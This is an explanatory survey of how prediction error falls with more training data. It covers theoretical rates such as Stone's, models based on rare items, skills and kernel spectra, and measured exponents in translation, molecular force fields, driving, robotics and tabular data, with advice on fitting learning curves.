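*Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* (Ching, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the error of a transformer pretrained for in-context learning falls at Stone's rate in n, the number of examples in its input. For example, each pretraining sequence might contain house sales from a different city, and the trained model then receives n sales from a new city and predicts the price of one more house. The proof constructs a transformer that gives more weight to the examples closest to the new house and then fits a polynomial to them, with its layers carrying out steps of gradient descent. On the order of log n parameters are enough because the same operations apply to every example.

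With s = 2, four input variables and 10,000 examples per sequence, the theorem requires on the order of 100,000 pretraining sequences, ignoring a constant factor. That is about a billion examples in total. In a simulation with three input variables and 15 to 35 examples per sequence, a transformer pretrained on 32 million sequences had lower error throughout than a standard local polynomial method, and its error fell with n in much the same way.

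### Reading a dimension from a measured exponent

We can turn Stone's formula around to ask what dimension a measured exponent implies:

d = 2s·(1 − β)/β

For β = 0.3, this gives about 4.7 effective dimensions if s = 1, 9.3 if s = 2, and about 23 if s = 5. The exponent determines only the ratio d/s, and we rarely know the smoothness s of a real task. We also can't determine from the exponent whether d is the dimension of the inputs or of the hardest step of a composition.

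The resulting dimension is also sensitive to errors in β. With s = 1, an exponent of 0.25 gives 6 dimensions and 0.35 gives 3.7. The formula is for squared error above that of the best possible predictor, so it doesn't directly apply to an exponent for classification error.

It also assumes that the outcomes are noisy. If they are exact, a method only has to fill in the gaps between known points, and for smooth functions the squared error falls roughly as n^(−2s/d). The same β of 0.3 then implies 6.7 dimensions for s = 1. (Some explanations of scaling laws use this noiseless version.)

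The calculation also assumes that the function is about as hard to learn as the hardest function of the same smoothness, and that the network learns it at the best possible rate. The true dimension may be higher than 4.7 if the function is easier than that, or lower if the network learns more slowly.

Finally, the exponent becomes visible only when n is large enough. Nagler and Langer point out that some earlier guarantees contain a factor of (log n)^4. For s = 1 and ten inputs, this factor makes the guaranteed error rise with more data until n passes ten billion. Their own guarantee has the same exponent but a much smaller logarithmic factor, and it falls from n = 3 onwards. Fan and Gu also warn that the constants may grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

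Every β between 0 and 1 corresponds to some ratio d/s, so we can always calculate a ratio that fits. To test the theory, we have to measure the dimension separately and check whether it predicts the exponent.

### What the theorems assume about training

The main objection to these theorems is that most of them describe the network with the smallest training error in its class, which nobody knows how to find for a large network. In Schmidt-Hieber's theorem, Δ is the average optimisation error, measured on the training data. If Δ is small enough, the network achieves the rate for compositions. Otherwise, its excess error is of the same order as Δ, so a procedure whose Δ falls only as n^(−0.2) has a β of 0.2, however simple the function is. Schmidt-Hieber leaves open how fast Δ falls under stochastic gradient descent. Ching and colleagues also require the training error to be close to its minimum,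 and they don't prove that gradient methods achieve this.

Oversized networks can nearly minimise the training error without reaching the optimal rate, according to a proof cited in *Learning of deep neural network regression estimates using gradient descent with pruning* (Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer, 2026). Many theorems therefore prescribe a network size. For example, the width in *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2025) depends on the function's smoothness and on the largest number of variables in any step, neither of which we know in practice.

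This part of the objection has fairly good answers. Kohler and Langer suggest using validation data to choose the network's size, which usually increases the error by only a constant factor. *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) limits the size of the weights instead of their number, and its guarantee for compositions holds for networks of any width.

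### What gradient descent can guarantee

Kohler and colleagues answer the objection about training more directly. They start with a network that has many more weights than there are examples, and keep only a few randomly chosen connections into each neuron after the first layer. The output weights start at zero. Gradient descent takes steps of at most 1/n and stops when the step sizes add up to about 1, so it takes at least about n steps but doesn't move the weights far. They prove that this training reaches Stone's rate up to logarithmic factors, and a faster rate if the inputs lie near a low-dimensional surface. For networks with one hidden layer, they cite a 2024 result that gradient descent achieves a rate of about n^(−1/2) under a condition similar to Barron's.

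Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* that when a standard fully connected network is trained by ordinary or stochastic gradient descent, its predictions stay close to those of the neural tangent kernel. The network therefore inherits the kernel's rate, which is optimal for functions that are smooth as measured by the kernel. However, the network has to be extremely wide. In a typical case with β = 1/2, the width grows as n^2.5, where n is the number of training examples, so 10,000 examples require at least ten billion neurons per layer, ignoring constants.

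Neither proof shows that gradient descent achieves the faster rate for compositions. Both approximate the network by a linear model around its starting weights. Several earlier proofs also rely on the inner weights staying near their starting values, according to *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* (2026). The network therefore learns few new features in all of these proofs, although learning new features gave it its advantage over wavelets.

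Gradient descent may also be unable to learn some compositions in a reasonable time, even with plenty of data. One possible example has 100 random yes-or-no inputs, and the answer is whether an odd number of 20 particular inputs are "yes". We can build this function from steps with two variables each, so by the composition theorem it should be learnable from few examples. About 80 error-free examples are almost always enough to identify the 20 inputs, but only by ruling out the other 5×10²⁰ possible groups.

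Gradient descent learns from averages over examples, and here those averages contain almost no information. A rule based on only 19 of the right inputs is no better than guessing. An average accurate to 0.001 can rule out at most about a million groups of inputs, so a method that uses only such averages needs about 5×10¹⁴ of them. Even if every weight in a million-weight network gave a useful average at each step, training would take about 500 million steps. This limit doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about which problems are hard to compute.

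The example is extreme because predictions don't improve until the method has found all 20 inputs. With house prices, a model that has learned only the effect of location already predicts better than one that has learned nothing, so gradient descent can improve the model gradually from there.

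## Simplified models that can be solved exactly

If we fix one data distribution and one simple learning method, we can often calculate the average learning curve, whereas a theorem about every smooth function can only bound the error. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares such solvable models to the hydrogen atom, which physicists can solve exactly and use to build intuition about harder cases. Real data and networks rarely meet the models' assumptions, so the predictions have to be checked against measured curves.

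### Memorising one item at a time

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, looked for the simplest model that could produce small exponents. He argues that a model with a fixed number of parameters and plenty of data has a β of 1/2 or 1, depending on the loss. The smaller exponents measured in deep learning therefore seem to require data of unlimited complexity, so his data contain infinitely many types of item. In the house example, each house belongs to one type, which fully determines whether it sells within a month. The method memorises the answer for every type it has seen and is wrong about all others.

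As with the houseboats, a type with probability p_k adds p_k(1 − p_k)^n to the expected error. The learning curve is the sum over all types:

error(n) = Σ p_k(1 − p_k)^n

Suppose p_k is proportional to k^(−(1+a)) for some positive a, which is called a Zipf distribution. The smaller a is, the larger the share of houses that belong to rare types. The exponent follows in three steps:

1. A type has probably appeared in the training set if p_k is above about 1/n. This holds for roughly the first n^(1/(1+a)) types.
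2. The total probability of all types beyond number K is proportional to K^(−a).
3. Setting K = n^(1/(1+a)) gives an error of order n^(−a/(1+a)).

For a = 1, the exponent is 1/2. We can take p_k = 1/(k(k+1)), so the first three types make up 50%, 17% and 8% of sales. After 10,000 sales, most of the first 100 types have appeared in the data, and all later types together make up only about 1% of sales. For a = 0.1, the exponent is only 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, and after 10,000 sales half of all new houses still belong to a type that has not appeared in the data.

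| Training examples n | Error for a = 1 | Error for a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.9% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 0.89% | 51% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.089% | 34% |
| Data needed to halve the error | 4 times | about 2,000 times |

If there are instead a finite number of equally common types, the error falls exponentially with n, and if the probabilities fall exponentially with k, it falls as 1/n. An exponent well below 1 therefore requires a heavy tail of rare types. Label noise adds a constant floor to the error and, for squared error, a term of order 1/n, but it leaves the exponent a/(1+a) unchanged.

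In this model β depends only on how often each type occurs, not on the architecture or the right answers. If rare types become even rarer in both the training data and future cases, a rises and so does β, but if they become rarer only in the training data, β falls. When training frequencies fall as k^(−(1+b)) and future cases keep their old frequencies, the same three steps give β = a/(1+b). With a = 1, flattening the training frequencies from b = 1 to b = 0.1 raises β from 0.5 to 0.91, while steepening them to b = 2 lowers it to 0.33.

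The main weakness is that the method never generalises from one type to a similar one. Hutter calls the model totally unrealistic as an account of deep learning, though he thinks it captures a true reason for the power laws. The results would carry over to inputs that never repeat exactly, such as photographs, if we could group similar inputs in advance. But a real method forms its groups from the data, and those groups may get finer as n grows.

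Shared structure can even change the shape of the curve. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's items with data generated by several layers of hidden rules. A network trained on such layered data can infer a rule from correlations and apply it to combinations it has never seen. When the rules are equally common, the error stays high until it drops at around n = v·m^L examples, where v is the number of symbols, m the number of ways to write each one and L the number of layers. With v = 10 and m = 5, this is about 1,250 examples for three layers and 6,250 for four.

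### Skills in place of items

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) replace items with skills, which they call quanta. A skill can be a fact or a procedure, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. They assume that a network either has a skill or lacks it, that it learns the most frequently used skills first, and that these frequencies follow a Zipf distribution.

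A network learns a skill once the training set contains a threshold number τ of examples that use it. The cutoff for p_k in the first step of the derivation is then τ/n instead of 1/n, so the exponent is still a/(1+a). Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, derive the same result for any fixed threshold. If each skill takes 1,000 examples instead of one, reaching a given error takes about 1,000 times as much data, but the exponent is the same. An architecture that lowers τ therefore reduces B but does not change β.

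The model also covers network size. If each skill takes the same number of parameters, the number of skills a network can hold is proportional to its parameter count N, and the error falls as N^(−a). With a = 0.4, the exponent is 0.4 for size and 0.29 for data. Michaud and colleagues compared this relation between the two exponents with published values, but the values were too messy to support or contradict it.

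Multitask sparse parity is a dataset with known skills, built to test the mechanism. Each input has 500 control bits, exactly one of which is on, and 100 task bits. The control bit that is on selects one of 500 subtasks, and the answer is whether an odd number of that subtask's three task bits are on. There are only 161,700 possible groups of three bits, so gradient descent can find the right one, unlike the group of 20 in the earlier parity example. With a = 0.4, the most common subtask made up about 35% of the examples and the rarest about 0.006%.

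Michaud and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on between 10,000 and 5 million examples. The networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, and the many abrupt drops in error added up to a smooth curve. The number of subtasks learned grew approximately as n^(1/(1+a)), as the model predicts. The error matched the model less well, with β substantially higher than a/(1+a) in runs with small a. Michaud and colleagues attribute this to early stopping, which ended training before the networks had learned every subtask they could.

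*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) derived the exponents from the training process. Its simplified network starts with a ready-made function for each skill and only has to learn how strongly to use it. That strength is the product of two weights, one in each layer. Growth in one weight speeds up growth in the other, so the network learns each skill along an S-shaped curve. Every example involves just one skill, so the skills don't interfere and the equations for each can be solved separately. The solution confirms the exponents for data, a/(1+a), and for network size, a.

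Nam and colleagues also applied the model to an ordinary two-layer network, which has to discover the functions. They found by experiment that a network trained on a single skill needed about 800 examples of it, and put that number into the model. The model then predicted fairly well when a network would learn each of five skills. At a = 0.6, the most common skill makes up 59% of the data and the rarest 4.5%, so a network sees 800 examples of the most common skill after about 1,350 examples in total, and 800 of the rarest after about 17,700. The real networks learned more abruptly than the model, perhaps because they treat a handful of examples of a rare skill as noise.

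This shows that separate skills with Zipf frequencies are enough to produce the exponent. It is much less clear whether natural tasks consist of such skills, and a first test on language models was too imprecise to settle the question. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete. Skills may also build on one another, in which case frequency alone would not determine the order in which a network learns them. In this model, network size and data independently limit the number of skills learned, but larger networks often learn more from the same data.

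### Kernel regression

In kernel regression, each training example affects predictions for similar inputs. A kernel is a formula for the similarity of two inputs. The predicted price of a new house, for example, is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training houses, with weights chosen to fit their known prices. The neural tangent kernel describes very wide neural networks, so results about kernel regression also apply to those networks.

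A kernel and a distribution of inputs together define a list of basic patterns, called eigenfunctions, which add up to the function we want to learn. On the road from the motorway to the river, the patterns are roughly waves, with wavelengths that start long and get shorter down the list. Each pattern has an eigenvalue, which measures how readily the kernel fits it. The list of eigenvalues is called the kernel's spectrum.

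Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived a formula for the average learning curve with any kernel and any data distribution. The derivation uses a method from statistical physics and strictly applies only to very large n, but the formula matched their experiments well even for small training sets. If the eigenvalues fall as k^(−2) and there is no noise or penalty, a fit to n examples recovers, on average, about 98% of pattern number n/10, 29% of number n and 0.4% of number 10n. The method therefore learns roughly the first n patterns from n examples, and the squared error is roughly the target's total squared weight in the remaining patterns.

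If the target's squared weights fall as k^(−(1+c)), their sum beyond pattern n falls as n^(−c), so β = c. But if the eigenvalues fall as k^(−α), β cannot exceed 2α, because the fit also misses a small part of the leading patterns.

Two tasks can therefore have similar inputs but different learning curves. Canatar and colleagues used the neural tangent kernel of a two-layer network to classify MNIST handwritten digits. The error fell faster for telling 0 from 1 than for telling 8 from 9. The two tasks had very similar eigenvalues, but the target for 0 and 1 had more of its weight in the leading patterns.

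### A slower rate once noise dominates

When outcomes are noisy, fitting M patterns leaves an error of about M^(−c) from the missing patterns and adds an estimation error of about σ²·M/n, where σ² is the noise variance. This is the same balance as for the bins. With the best M, the error exceeds that of the best possible predictor by an amount of order n^(−c/(1+c)). While n is small, though, the missing patterns add much more error than the noise does, and the error falls at the faster rate n^(−c).

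Cui, Loureiro and colleagues (2021) showed in *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression* that if c is at most 1 and we tune the penalty for each n, the exponent drops at around n = (1/σ²)^(1/c), when the noiseless error has fallen to the size of the noise variance. Suppose c = 0.5 and the noise variance is 1% of the target's variance. The exponent then drops from 0.5 to 0.33 at about 10,000 examples, and halving the excess error takes eight times as much data instead of four. With a noise variance of 0.01%, the drop comes at about 100 million examples. With no penalty, the excess error eventually levels off at a value proportional to the noise variance.

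Cui and colleagues added artificial noise to the labels of real datasets, estimated the spectrum and the target's weights from the data, and predicted the slopes of the learning curves without fitting the curves. The predictions agreed well with the measurements, though not every dataset provided a test of the change of rate. For pictures of T-shirts and coats, the plateau was clear without a penalty, but with a tuned penalty only the faster rate appeared in the available range. For the critical temperatures of superconducting materials, the two predicted exponents are about 0.25 and 0.20, which are hard to tell apart on a measured curve.

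### Predicted and measured exponents

In *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019) tested the rule about the first n patterns on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The MNIST task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the CIFAR-10 task was to tell two groups of five categories apart.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured β | about 0.4 | about 0.1 |
| β predicted from the target's weights | 0.36 | 0.07 |
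| Data needed to halve the error, from measured β | 6 times | 1,000 times |
| Data needed to halve the error, from predicted β | 7 times | 20,000 times |
| Numbers per image | 784 | 3,072 |
| Effective dimension | about 15 | about 35 |

The predicted exponents are close to the measured ones and reflect the large difference between the tasks. For CIFAR-10, though, even the small gap between the predicted and measured exponents greatly changes the estimate of how much data is needed. The prediction also uses the labels of a large dataset, so it can't replace collecting data for a new task. Two different kernels gave essentially the same exponents, and so did regression and classification, which Spigler and colleagues say has yet to be explained.

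They also proved that β = 2s/d for random functions of smoothness s, without noise and with training points on a regular grid, as long as the kernel is not too rough. If d were the number of pixels, the MNIST exponent would imply that the function has about 157 derivatives. So they measured an effective dimension from how quickly the distance between nearest neighbours shrinks as images are added. With d = 15 for MNIST, the implied smoothness is a more believable 3, and with d = 35 for CIFAR-10 it is 1.75. Both values come from the measured exponents, so they don't test the formula, but they suggest that dimension explains only part of the difference between the tasks. If the two tasks were equally smooth, going from 15 to 35 dimensions would lower β from 0.4 to 0.17, not to the measured 0.1.

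According to kernel theory, new labels for the same images can change β because they change the target's weights on the kernel's patterns. A new architecture can also change β because it has a different kernel with different patterns. The theory can overestimate the error of a network that learns new features. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) explains that such a network's effective kernel moves towards the target during training.

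The power-law spectrum is also an assumption. Cui and colleagues found that it fit some datasets reasonably well but saw no firm reason to expect it. The blog post *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) similarly notes that derivations of scaling laws often start from synthetic data with such a spectrum, without explaining why real data would have one.

### Variance-limited and resolution-limited scaling

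Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, distinguish two reasons why error falls with more data. Scaling is variance-limited when the model has a fixed size and the data are plentiful. The variance of the fitted parameters around their final values is then proportional to 1/n, and the error approaches the model's own floor at that rate. With ten bins on the road, for example, the excess error over the best possible predictor is 0.00083 + 10/n, so the part above 0.00083 has a β of 1. This exponent would be the same for almost any task, and *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) calls it trivial.

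Scaling is resolution-limited when the model is large and the data are the bottleneck. The training examples are scattered over the surface on which the data lie, called the data manifold, and the model has to interpolate between them. On a surface with d intrinsic dimensions, the gaps between examples shrink as n^(−1/d). If the true function is smooth and the model joins neighbouring points with straight pieces, its error is roughly proportional to the square of the gap. The squared error is therefore roughly proportional to the fourth power of the gap, so β = 4/d. Halving the squared error takes twice as much data when d = 4 and about 1,000 times as much when d = 40.

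Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, had proposed this explanation for network size. If the number of pieces is proportional to the number of parameters N, the error falls as N^(−4/d). They tested this by measuring d and the exponent separately. In artificial tasks, they varied d and trained one network to learn the answers produced by another, random network. The results confirmed the relation. They also tested it on image classifiers and GPT-type language models. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the datasets behind this evidence as small.

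This evidence concerns network size. Bahri and colleagues extended the argument to the number of training examples. We can roughly check this extension by calculating 4/d from the effective dimensions d that Spigler and colleagues measured. This gives exponents of 0.27 for MNIST and 0.11 for CIFAR-10, while the measured kernel exponents were 0.4 and 0.1.

The same task can show both kinds of scaling at once. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* stresses that error falls with the resolution-limited exponent as the scarce resource grows, and with an exponent of 1 as the plentiful one grows. An engineer who adds data to a small network might measure β = 1 for the error above that network's floor, while a much larger network on the same task has β = 0.1. The small network's exponent would be a poor predictor of how error falls when data and network size increase together.

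If the manifold explanation is right, adding variation to the data in new directions, such as random backgrounds behind photographed objects, should raise d and lower β. Relabelling the same images should affect β only if it changes the smoothness of the function, and architecture should have little effect. But Hutter notes that Sharma and Kaplan measured d in the network's penultimate layer, not in the raw inputs, so a different architecture could also change d. The explanation doesn't fit functions with sharp jumps, and noisy outcomes lower the exponent. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) calls it unclear how such theories apply to large language models.

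### The same exponent from different causes

The exponent for kernels with noise, c/(1+c), has the same form as Hutter's a/(1+a). If we set c = 2s/d, it becomes Stone's 2s/(2s+d). Novikov points out that researchers had also derived Hutter's formula independently for people who learn debugging, assembly and repair work. A slope of 0.29 is therefore compatible with several quite different explanations:

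| Explanation | Formula for β | Value that gives β = 0.29 | β after adding substantial label noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare items or skills | a/(1+a) | a = 0.4 | 0.29 |
| Kernel regression, clean labels | c | c = 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Kernel regression, noisy labels | c/(1+c) | c = 0.4 | 0.29 |
| Smooth function, clean labels | 2s/d | d = 7s | 0.22 |
| Smooth function, noisy labels | 2s/(2s+d) | d = 5s | 0.29 |

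The last column suggests that adding label noise could distinguish some of these models. If the labels start out clean, noise should eventually double the factor by which the training data must grow to halve the error, from about 11 to 23, in the kernel and smooth-function models. In the item model, it should leave the exponent unchanged. Noise can't distinguish kernel regression from the smooth-function model, because for many kernels they describe the same process.

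Another test is to make rare types more common in the training set while future cases stay the same. The item model predicts that this will raise β. For a smooth function, only B should change, not β, as long as every region keeps a fixed share of the examples. Researchers can also track the error on individual cases as n grows. If each case depends on one skill, its error should drop suddenly, whereas for a smooth function it should shrink gradually. But a gradual decline doesn't rule out skills, because error would also shrink gradually on a case that depends on many of them.

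## Measured learning curves in images, speech, translation and other fields

Different explanations can predict the same data exponent β, so an engineer can't work out from theory alone how fast the error on a new task will fall. The engineer has to measure a learning curve, and the exponent depends a good deal on how they measure it.

### How to measure a curve

Suppose we have 70,000 house sales and want to know whether to buy more. A careful measurement has six steps:

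1. Set aside 6,000 sales as a test set and score every model on it.
2. Shuffle the other 64,000 and take subsets of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on, each containing the one before.
3. Choose the model's size and settings again for each subset, using validation data. A model tuned only for 64,000 sales may do needlessly badly on 1,000, which makes the curve look too steep.
4. Repeat every training run with other random subsets and starting weights, and average the results.
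5. Fit E + B·n^(−β), including the floor E, to all but the largest sizes.
6. Use the fit to forecast the error at the largest sizes, and compare the forecast with the measured error.

The last step matters because a formula with three free parameters will fit almost any smooth, flattening curve. Few studies carry out all six steps, mostly because of the cost.

In an early example from Bell Laboratories, *Learning Curves* (1993), Cortes, Jackel and colleagues wanted to avoid training poor classifiers on a whole database, so they estimated the floor from both the training error and the test error. In their model, the test error is E + B·n^(−β) and the training error is E − B·n^(−β), so the floor, E, is halfway between the two at every n. The bins on the road follow the same pattern. With ten bins and 6,000 sales, the expected test error is 1.0025 and the expected training error is 0.9992. Their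 midpoint, 1.0008, is the floor for ten bins.

Cortes and colleagues tested the method on a new network for reading handwritten digits. Training it on all 60,000 examples would take three weeks, so they trained it on three smaller sets and predicted that its error at 60,000 would be less than half that of the older network. They then ran the full training, and the measured error agreed well with the prediction. The method doesn't work for large modern networks that fit their training data exactly, because their training error is zero at every n and can't be used to estimate the floor.

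They also found that tasks with higher floors had smaller exponents, and knew of no theory that explained this. The direction agrees with the worst-case bounds for classification, where β falls from 1 towards 1/2 as the error of the best rule in the class grows. But they suspected the pattern might come from the limited number of inputs (256).

### Hestness and colleagues' survey of four fields

In a 2017 study that used about 50 years of processor time, Hestness and colleagues shuffled each dataset and took subsets that roughly doubled in size at each step, over a range of two to three orders of magnitude. At each size they searched for the network that did best on a fixed validation set, and in most cases they also searched over training settings. They removed regularisation such as weight decay so that the size of the network would control its complexity.

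The exponents were about 0.13 for translation, 0.30 for speech recognition, and between 0.07 and 0.10 for predicting the next word or character of a text. The study's summary range of 0.07 to 0.35 leaves out one of its results, an exponent of 0.488 for ImageNet when the right category only has to be among the first five choices.

The best network size grew more slowly than the number of training examples n, as n^0.57 for images and n^0.69 for most of the word models. A simple theory that balances approximation error against estimation error predicts n^(1−β), which is about n^0.69 for images and n^0.93 for those word models. The theory correctly predicts that network size grows more slowly than the data, but these networks needed fewer extra parameters than it predicts. We shouldn't expect close agreement, because a parameter count is only a rough measure of complexity.

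At the largest training set sizes, errors tended to lie above the power law. Hestness and colleagues attributed this to poor tuning and limited memory, and for large language models they closed much of the gap by changing the batch size and step size. But errors approaching a floor would also bend the curve this way, and their fits for the best network at each size did not include a floor.

### Why translation had several exponents

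Hestness and colleagues measured learning curves for German-to-English translation in two ways. They first trained a network of fixed size on increasingly large portions of a set of 4.5 million sentence pairs. They then measured the curve using the best network at each data size.

| Networks on the curve | Floor in the fit | Data exponent β | Data needed to halve the fitted part of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
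| 17 million parameters | yes | 0.36 | 7 times |
| 48 million parameters | yes | 0.30 | 10 times |
| Best size for each n | no | 0.13 | about 200 times |

Choosing the best network size at each n gives the smallest exponent because the network grows with the data, so approximation error is part of what falls, and it falls slowly. A fixed network's approximation error is part of the floor and doesn't affect β. As with the bins on the road, the curve for the best size at each n is less steep than a fixed network's curve but never higher.

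The last exponent in the table is also lower because it describes the total error, without separating out a floor. These measurements don't show how much of the difference comes from approximation error and how much from the floor. The fixed-size exponents are the ones to use for a translator that has to run on a particular phone. Someone who can enlarge the network should expect error to fall more slowly than those exponents suggest, but to a lower final level.

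### Can a better architecture change the slope?

Hestness and colleagues found that better methods moved a curve down without making it steeper. Two quite different kinds of word model had exponents within about 1% of 0.066, and two kinds of speech recogniser both had 0.30. A different training procedure lowered the error of character models by about 5% and left the exponent almost unchanged. Because that exponent is so small, achieving the same 5% reduction by adding data would take about 70% more of it. They concluded that they had yet to find anything that affects the exponent.

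A clear counterexample comes from chemistry. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained networks to predict a molecule's energy and the force on each of its atoms. If we rotate a molecule, the forces rotate with it. An ordinary network has to learn this from examples, while an equivariant network has the rule built in. They compared an ordinary network with three that build in geometric structure to different degrees:

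| Architecture | Data exponent β | Error left after ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| No built-in symmetry | 0.31 | 49% |
| Symmetry through simple vectors | 0.39 | 41% |
| Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.50 | 32% |
| Symmetry through more detailed geometric features | 0.75 | 18% |

The advantage of built-in symmetry therefore grows with the amount of data. Adding a penalty for violating the symmetry raised the ordinary network's data exponent only slightly. The manifold explanation doesn't easily account for the large effect of building the symmetry in, because a molecule with n atoms has about 3n coordinates and removing rotations takes away only three dimensions.

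The exact exponents are less certain than their ranking. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh recorded the error at ten points during a single pass through 34 million molecules, rather than training a separate network for each amount of data. The data therefore grew only tenfold, and each later point also used more computation. Still, the finding fits the theory of composite functions, where a method that can use the right structure has a larger exponent than one that can't. The networks that Hestness and colleagues swapped for one another probably made more similar assumptions about their data than those Ngo and Ravanbakhsh compared.

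### Exponents from driving and robotics

*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) followed most of the six steps. Its network takes a camera picture and predicts the car's path over the next three seconds. The training sets ranged from 16 to 8,192 hours of driving, each twice the size of the one before and containing all the smaller ones. The test drives came from different regions.

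Robotics studies usually measure training data by the number of demonstrations. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained a simulated robot arm on three tasks and varied how precise the arm had to be. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) measured how much pretraining on a larger general collection of demonstrations improved a robot's average score.

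| Source | What the error measures | Training data | Floor in the fit | Data exponent β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo and Ravanbakhsh | Energies and forces in molecules | 3.4 to 34 million molecules | yes, close to zero | 0.31 to 0.75, by architecture |
| Naumann and colleagues | Distance from the car's true position after 3 seconds | 16 to 8,192 hours | yes, 54% of the highest error | 0.40 |
| Naumann and colleagues | Share of predictions more than 2 metres off | 16 to 8,192 hours | yes, 35% of the highest error | 0.40 |
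| Xu and colleagues | Failures to insert a peg | hundreds to thousands of demonstrations | no | 0.19 to 0.72, by tolerance |
| Xu and colleagues | Failures to stack two blocks | hundreds to thousands of demonstrations | no | 0.06 to 0.26, by block width |
| Xu and colleagues | Failures to roll a ball onto a target | hundreds to thousands of demonstrations | no | 0.07 to 0.50, by target size |
| *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* | Shortfall from a perfect score | 100,000 to 1 million demonstrations | no | about 0.10 |

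The last exponent comes from the published scores, which rose from 0.47 to 0.58 as the data grew tenfold. The paper reports a correlation of −0.99 for its power law, but it uses only four points, one of which is for a robot without the general training. The slope between the other three points falls from about 0.13 to 0.08, so the correlation is poor evidence for a straight line.

### Which exponents we can compare

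Comparisons are safest within a single study. Xu and colleagues used the same robot, learning method and measure of failure for every gap between peg and hole. When they reduced the gap from 10 mm to 4 mm, β fell from 0.72 to 0.19, and halving the failure rate took about 38 times as much data, up from 2.6 times. They estimate that no amount of data would let this system work with a gap below about 2.4 mm. Adding a camera to the robot's wrist lowered that limit, so it depends on the equipment as well as the task.

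Even these slopes may not be the exponents of the power-law region. On the hardest stacking task, the fitted line implies that the robot still fails about nine times out of ten with 2,000 demonstrations, so it may still be in the early part of its learning curve, where a model does little better than guess. Each point also comes from a single training run and averages that run's three best evaluations, which somewhat overstates the success rate.

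For driving, lane keeping had an exponent of 0.41 and lane changing 0.35 with the same network and the same measure, so lane changing probably improves more slowly. The driving fits subtract a floor and the robotics fits don't, so the difference between 0.40 for driving and 0.06 for stacking blocks doesn't show that driving is easier to learn. The driving network also had a fixed size, which makes its exponent more comparable to the 0.30 and 0.36 for fixed translation networks than to the 0.13 for the best network at each size.

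*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), from the robotaxi company Waymo, measured how error falls with more computation when the network and the data both grow. An exponent for computation has to be converted before it can be compared with an exponent for data. If error falls with exponent α in network size and β in data, the exponent for computation is αβ/(α+β), which is half of β when α and β are equal. For the molecular network with β = 0.75, the exponent for computation is only about 0.39.

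Studies also differ in what they count as an example. Waymo's training examples overlap because they come from a window that slides along each recording, so a million of them contain less information than a million separate scenes. In *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026), the error depends on both the number of demonstrations and the number of different objects in them. For a rubbish-disposal task with four objects, halving the number of demonstrations made the robot noticeably worse, but with sixteen objects it made hardly any difference.

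Better predictions of the next three seconds don't always lead to better driving. When Naumann and colleagues let their networks steer in a simulator, the distance between failures stopped increasing at 256 hours of training data, although prediction error kept falling up to 8,192 hours. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) also found that a model that imitates recorded drivers stopped improving in simulated driving after about 20,000 scenes. But Baniodeh and colleagues found that simulated failures kept falling as computation grew. They used far more data and a different definition of failure, so the results don't directly conflict.

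### Ordinary methods on tabular data

For spreadsheet-like data, the best evidence on the shape of learning curves comes from a database by Yan and colleagues. Its training sets start at 16 examples and grow by only 9% at a time, so it can reveal bumps that larger steps miss. An earlier version with steps four times as large showed irregularities in about 8% of curves, compared with 14% in the new one.

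If error follows a power law with a floor, it never rises as data is added, and each new example helps less than the one before. On the 72 most carefully chosen datasets, about 11% of curves rise significantly somewhere, and in about 10% the gains grow somewhere. Many of these curves do both. The statistical tests could produce up to 5% false alarms, so between a tenth and a seventh of the curves can't be power laws. The rest may not be power laws either, because an exponential curve also falls with shrinking gains.

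How often violations appear depends more on the method than on the dataset. They appeared in 2% of curves for gradient boosting and 3% for random forests, but in 28% for small neural networks and 58% for one type of support vector machine. Putting all inputs on a common scale removed most of the violations for neural networks but made little difference for most other methods. Yan and colleagues used default settings, without the retuning in step 3. Tuning can remove the peak that appears near an exact fit in linear regression, so it might also remove many of these violations, but they have not tested this.

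Irregular curves are also harder to fit. A power law with four free parameters had a typical squared error more than ten times as large on curves that rise at some point as on curves that never rise. Because the curves of different methods often cross, the best method on a small sample may not be the best on a large one. According to earlier work, using fitted formulas to pick a method often works no better than picking the one with the lowest error at the largest sample size measured so far.

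### What goes wrong when we extend a curve

Leaving the floor out of the fit is the most common mistake. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, this can lower an estimated exponent by more than a factor of two. In the paper's example, which concerns the size of language models, the exponent nearly doubles once the fit includes a floor. The same problem arises with data.

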